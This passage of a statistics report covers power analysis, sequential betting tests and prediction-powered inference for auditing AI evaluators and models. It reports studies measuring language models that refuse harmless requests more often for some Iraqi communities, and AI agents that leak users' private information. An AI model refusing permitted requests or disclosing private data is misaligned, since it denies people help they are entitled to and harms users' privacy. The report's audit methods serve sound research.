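After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equaled the observed one. *The corruption of power* (Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen, 2023) describes this as an old habit in physiology, where researchers use it to argue that a study found nothing because its sample was too small.

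This "observed power" is just the p-value in another form. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.20 corresponds to about 25%, and one of 0.50 to about 10% (author's calculations for a two-sided test). Every non-significant result therefore has low observed power, whatever the sample size.

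In the English and Spanish audit, the observed gap was 7 points (p = 0.07), and the power to detect a true gap of that size was 44%. The power figure provides no evidence beyond the p-value about whether this gap is real. It is useful only for planning the next audit, and only if a 7-point gap would matter.

The minimum detectable gap depends on the design and the variation in the ratings, not on the observed gap. Auditors can calculate it before or after collecting data. Once they have the data, though, the confidence interval shows more directly which gaps remain plausible.

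### Qistas: stating the limits in advance

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, published a protocol for testing how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. It measures models' behavior directly, so it is not an audit of agreement with human raters, but it plans for the same statistical problems. In October 2026, before running any model, they registered their hypotheses, tests, corrections and exclusion rules. They also calculated what each test could detect:

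| Test | Planned size | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the quality of answers about two groups | 100 pairs | 0.32 standard deviations, allowing for similar prompts |
| Reliance on stereotypes | 60 ambiguous questions | The stereotyped choice in 66% to 72% of answers that name a person |
| Unequal refusal, original plan | 30 pairs | A 91:9 split among 9 discordant pairs |
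| Unequal refusal, final plan | 50 pairs | An 84:16 split among 15 discordant pairs |

Each refusal pair contains two harmless requests that differ only in the group they mention. A pair is discordant if the model answers one request and refuses the other. In the table, 30% of pairs are assumed to be discordant. Alseelawi and Aljumaily raised the number of refusal pairs from 30 to 50 because the calculation showed that 30 could reveal only very large bias. Even 50 is few, because detecting a model that refuses one group three times as often as the other would take about 30 discordant pairs, which is 60% of the set and twice the assumed share.

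The protocol also limits significance testing. Results for a single domain, such as religion, usually rest on 30 to 40 pairs, so they will appear with intervals but no significance test. If a slice of the data has fewer than 25 pairs, the software labels it "insufficient sample" and gives only an interval. Because the software applies this rule automatically, no one can make an exception for an interesting result.

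The published limits are still too optimistic because they apply to a single test at the 5% level. The plan applies a Holm correction across 10 to 12 models and counts a finding only if two complete runs both reach significance. With 15 discordant pairs, the strictest step of the correction requires at least 14 to go the same way, which reduces the power to detect an 84:16 split in one run from about 80% to 28%. Requiring significance in both runs lowers power further. It would be 8% if the runs were independent, but it is probably higher because the runs share the same prompts and so are likely to give similar results (author's calculations). A simulation that included the correction and the second run would have shown this loss of power.

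Human labor limits the design too. Alseelawi and Aljumaily estimate that checking the responses of 12 models would take about 576 rater-hours, and they will reduce the sample sizes if the budget cannot cover those hours. When they published the protocol, they had written 16 of the 50 refusal pairs.

### Treating weak subgroup comparisons as descriptive

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether 15 AI agents that operate a user's applications disclose private information inappropriately. Each agent faced the same 117 scenarios, divided into three types of failure (75, 24 and 18 scenarios). Goel and Gurevych calculated minimum detectable differences for each type and decided to treat comparisons between types as descriptive.

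The paper's power calculation understates the minimum detectable differences. The paper presents its figures as comparisons of two proportions, but they match the formula for comparing one proportion with a fixed value. For two separate samples of 18 scenarios, the minimum detectable difference is about 32 percentage points instead of 26, and for the full set it is 16 instead of 12 (this report's calculations, using the paper's assumed leakage rate of about 65%). A paired test could probably detect smaller differences, since the agents share scenarios.

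The text also goes further than the rule allows. It describes three patterns of behavior across the failure types and highlights a 24-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7, which leaked information in 6 of the 18 scenarios of one type and 7 of the 75 of another. That difference would be significant if tested alone, but not after correcting for the 45 such comparisons among 15 agents (author's calculation). The paper also reports retrospective power above 99% for four large observed differences, which adds no information beyond the differences themselves.

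### Saving ratings by oversampling and sharing items

Oversampling a small item group makes the gap estimate much more precise for the same number of ratings, but makes the estimate of overall agreement less precise. Suppose 10% of conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and the auditor samples equal numbers of each. To estimate agreement across all conversations, the auditor must weight the two languages by their true shares, and needs 64% more items than with a simple random sample to reach the same precision (author's calculation). An auditor who needs both estimates should calculate the sample size for each.

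For rater groups, oversampling means recruiting more people from the small group, not collecting more ratings from its few members.

Having every rater group judge the same items reduces the number of ratings needed, because differences in item difficulty cancel when the groups are compared. In the worked plan with an 8-point standard deviation, 88 raters per group were enough when everybody judged the same 200 comments. With a separate set of 200 comments for each group, no number of raters would give 80% power, because the sets would differ in difficulty by chance (author's calculation, assuming an item standard deviation of about 13 points). But sharing items means every comment needs ratings from every group, so the hardest group to recruit limits how many comments the audit can cover.

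### Stopping early with a sequential test

An auditor who tests the data after every batch and stops at the first significant result will too often report a gap that doesn't exist. If the true gap is zero, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive rate of about 14%, and testing after each of ten gives about 19% (author's calculations).

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that allows the auditor to check the results at any time. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model treats two groups differently. For an audit of item groups, it could work like this:

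1. Before each round, choose a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5 using only past results.
2. Draw one item from each group. Record 1 if the evaluator matches the human label and 0 if it does not.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × (first result − second result).
4. Stop and declare a gap if the wealth reaches 20.

With a stake of 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% if the evaluator matches only the first label, shrinks by 20% if it matches only the second, and otherwise stays the same. If agreement is equal in both groups, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks it.

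The savings depend on the size of the gap. For agreement rates of 85% and 80%, an auditor who knew the best stake in advance would need about 690 pairs of items on average, compared with 903 for a fixed audit with 80% power. For rates of 85% and 70%, about 95 pairs would be enough (author's calculations). Real auditors need more pairs because they have to learn the stake during the test. If the gap is smaller than expected, the test may also run much longer than a fixed audit would have.

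Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary permutation test after each batch greatly raised the false positive rate. Correcting for the repetition made the test slower than the betting method in most cases.

The method can also handle a tolerance. The auditor subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each round, splits the starting wealth between two games, one for each direction, and requires the wealth in either game to reach 40 times its starting amount. Weighting the results can correct for uneven sampling, but the theoretical limit on the expected number of rounds grows with the square of the largest weight. Sampling one type of item at a quarter of its natural rate could therefore multiply that limit by 16.

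Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the observed gap, because the auditor stops when the data look most extreme.

The 5% guarantee holds only if each round brings new information. If the same few people supply all the labels, their habits can make the wealth grow even when the evaluator agrees equally well with the wider groups. In an audit of rater groups, each round could instead compare the agreement rates of one new rater from each group.

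Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, extend the method to many groups, each with its own gambler betting that the system departs from a set standard. With four groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the wealth that at least one gambler must reach from 20 to 80. If all four had a wealth of 3, none would be near 80, but the product of their wealths would be 81, above the ordinary threshold of 20. Multiplying the wealths therefore detects problems sooner when many groups are affected, while averaging them works better when only a few are. Bharti and colleagues combine the two rules to get most of the benefit of each.

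These faster tests show only that the system fails for some group, not which one. Multiplying also assumes the groups' data are independent, so it isn't suitable when several rater groups judge the same items.

### Combining human labels with a model's scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's scores on many items to get more information from a small set of human labels. To estimate the average human score, it starts with the model's average and corrects it:

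estimate = average model score on all items + average of (human score − model score) on the labeled items

The labeled items must be a random sample, so that the model's errors on them represent its errors on the other items. The method's confidence interval includes the uncertainty of the correction. A refinement gives the model less weight when its scores predict human scores poorly.

Arawjo built this correction for nine common statistical tests into evalstats, a free Python package. One demonstration used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models scored each essay, and their average score agreed well with trained human raters on a sample (weighted kappa 0.66). The raw model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), including in three of the six pairs of topics, but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47).

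With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, it gave a significant result 5% of the time, as a valid test should if the topics are equal. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, the uncorrected test gave false positives about 37% of the time, even with a judge whose kappa was 0.81.

The number of human labels that the method saves depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the model's scores and the human ones:

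effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all items))

If 30 of 300 items are labeled and ρ² is 0.4, the estimate is as precise as one from 47 labels without the model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per group and considers a model with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Any adjustment to the model's prompt needs separate items, because adjusting it on the labeled sample would make the model's errors look smaller than they are.

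### Why the audited evaluator cannot stand in for the humans

An auditor can use the evaluator's scores to help estimate how people would rate the essays in each group, but not how well the evaluator agrees with those people. Measuring agreement means comparing the evaluator's labels with human labels, so if the auditor fills in missing human labels with the evaluator's own, those pairs always match and measured agreement rises toward 100% in every group.

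Prediction-powered inference would prevent the false result but would not reduce the number of human labels needed. The predicted outcome is "match" for every item, so it has no correlation with the real matches and misses. With a ρ² of zero, adding the predictions to 300 human labels gives no more precision than using the 300 labels alone.

A second model could help, because its disagreements with the evaluator may reveal some of the evaluator's errors. Suppose both match 85% of human yes-or-no labels and make their errors independently. The second model's agreement with the evaluator then predicts human agreement with the evaluator with a ρ² of 0.33, and 300 human labels among 3,000 items give about as much precision as 426 would alone. If the second model repeats half of the evaluator's errors, ρ² falls to 0.17, below Arawjo's minimum (author's calculations). Models trained on similar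 data may well share that many errors. The auditor also needs a random sample of human labels from every group, since the second model may have the same bias as the evaluator.

In an audit of rater groups, even an excellent second model cannot replace recruiting raters, because it can predict how the raters on the panel would judge more items but provides no information about anyone else.
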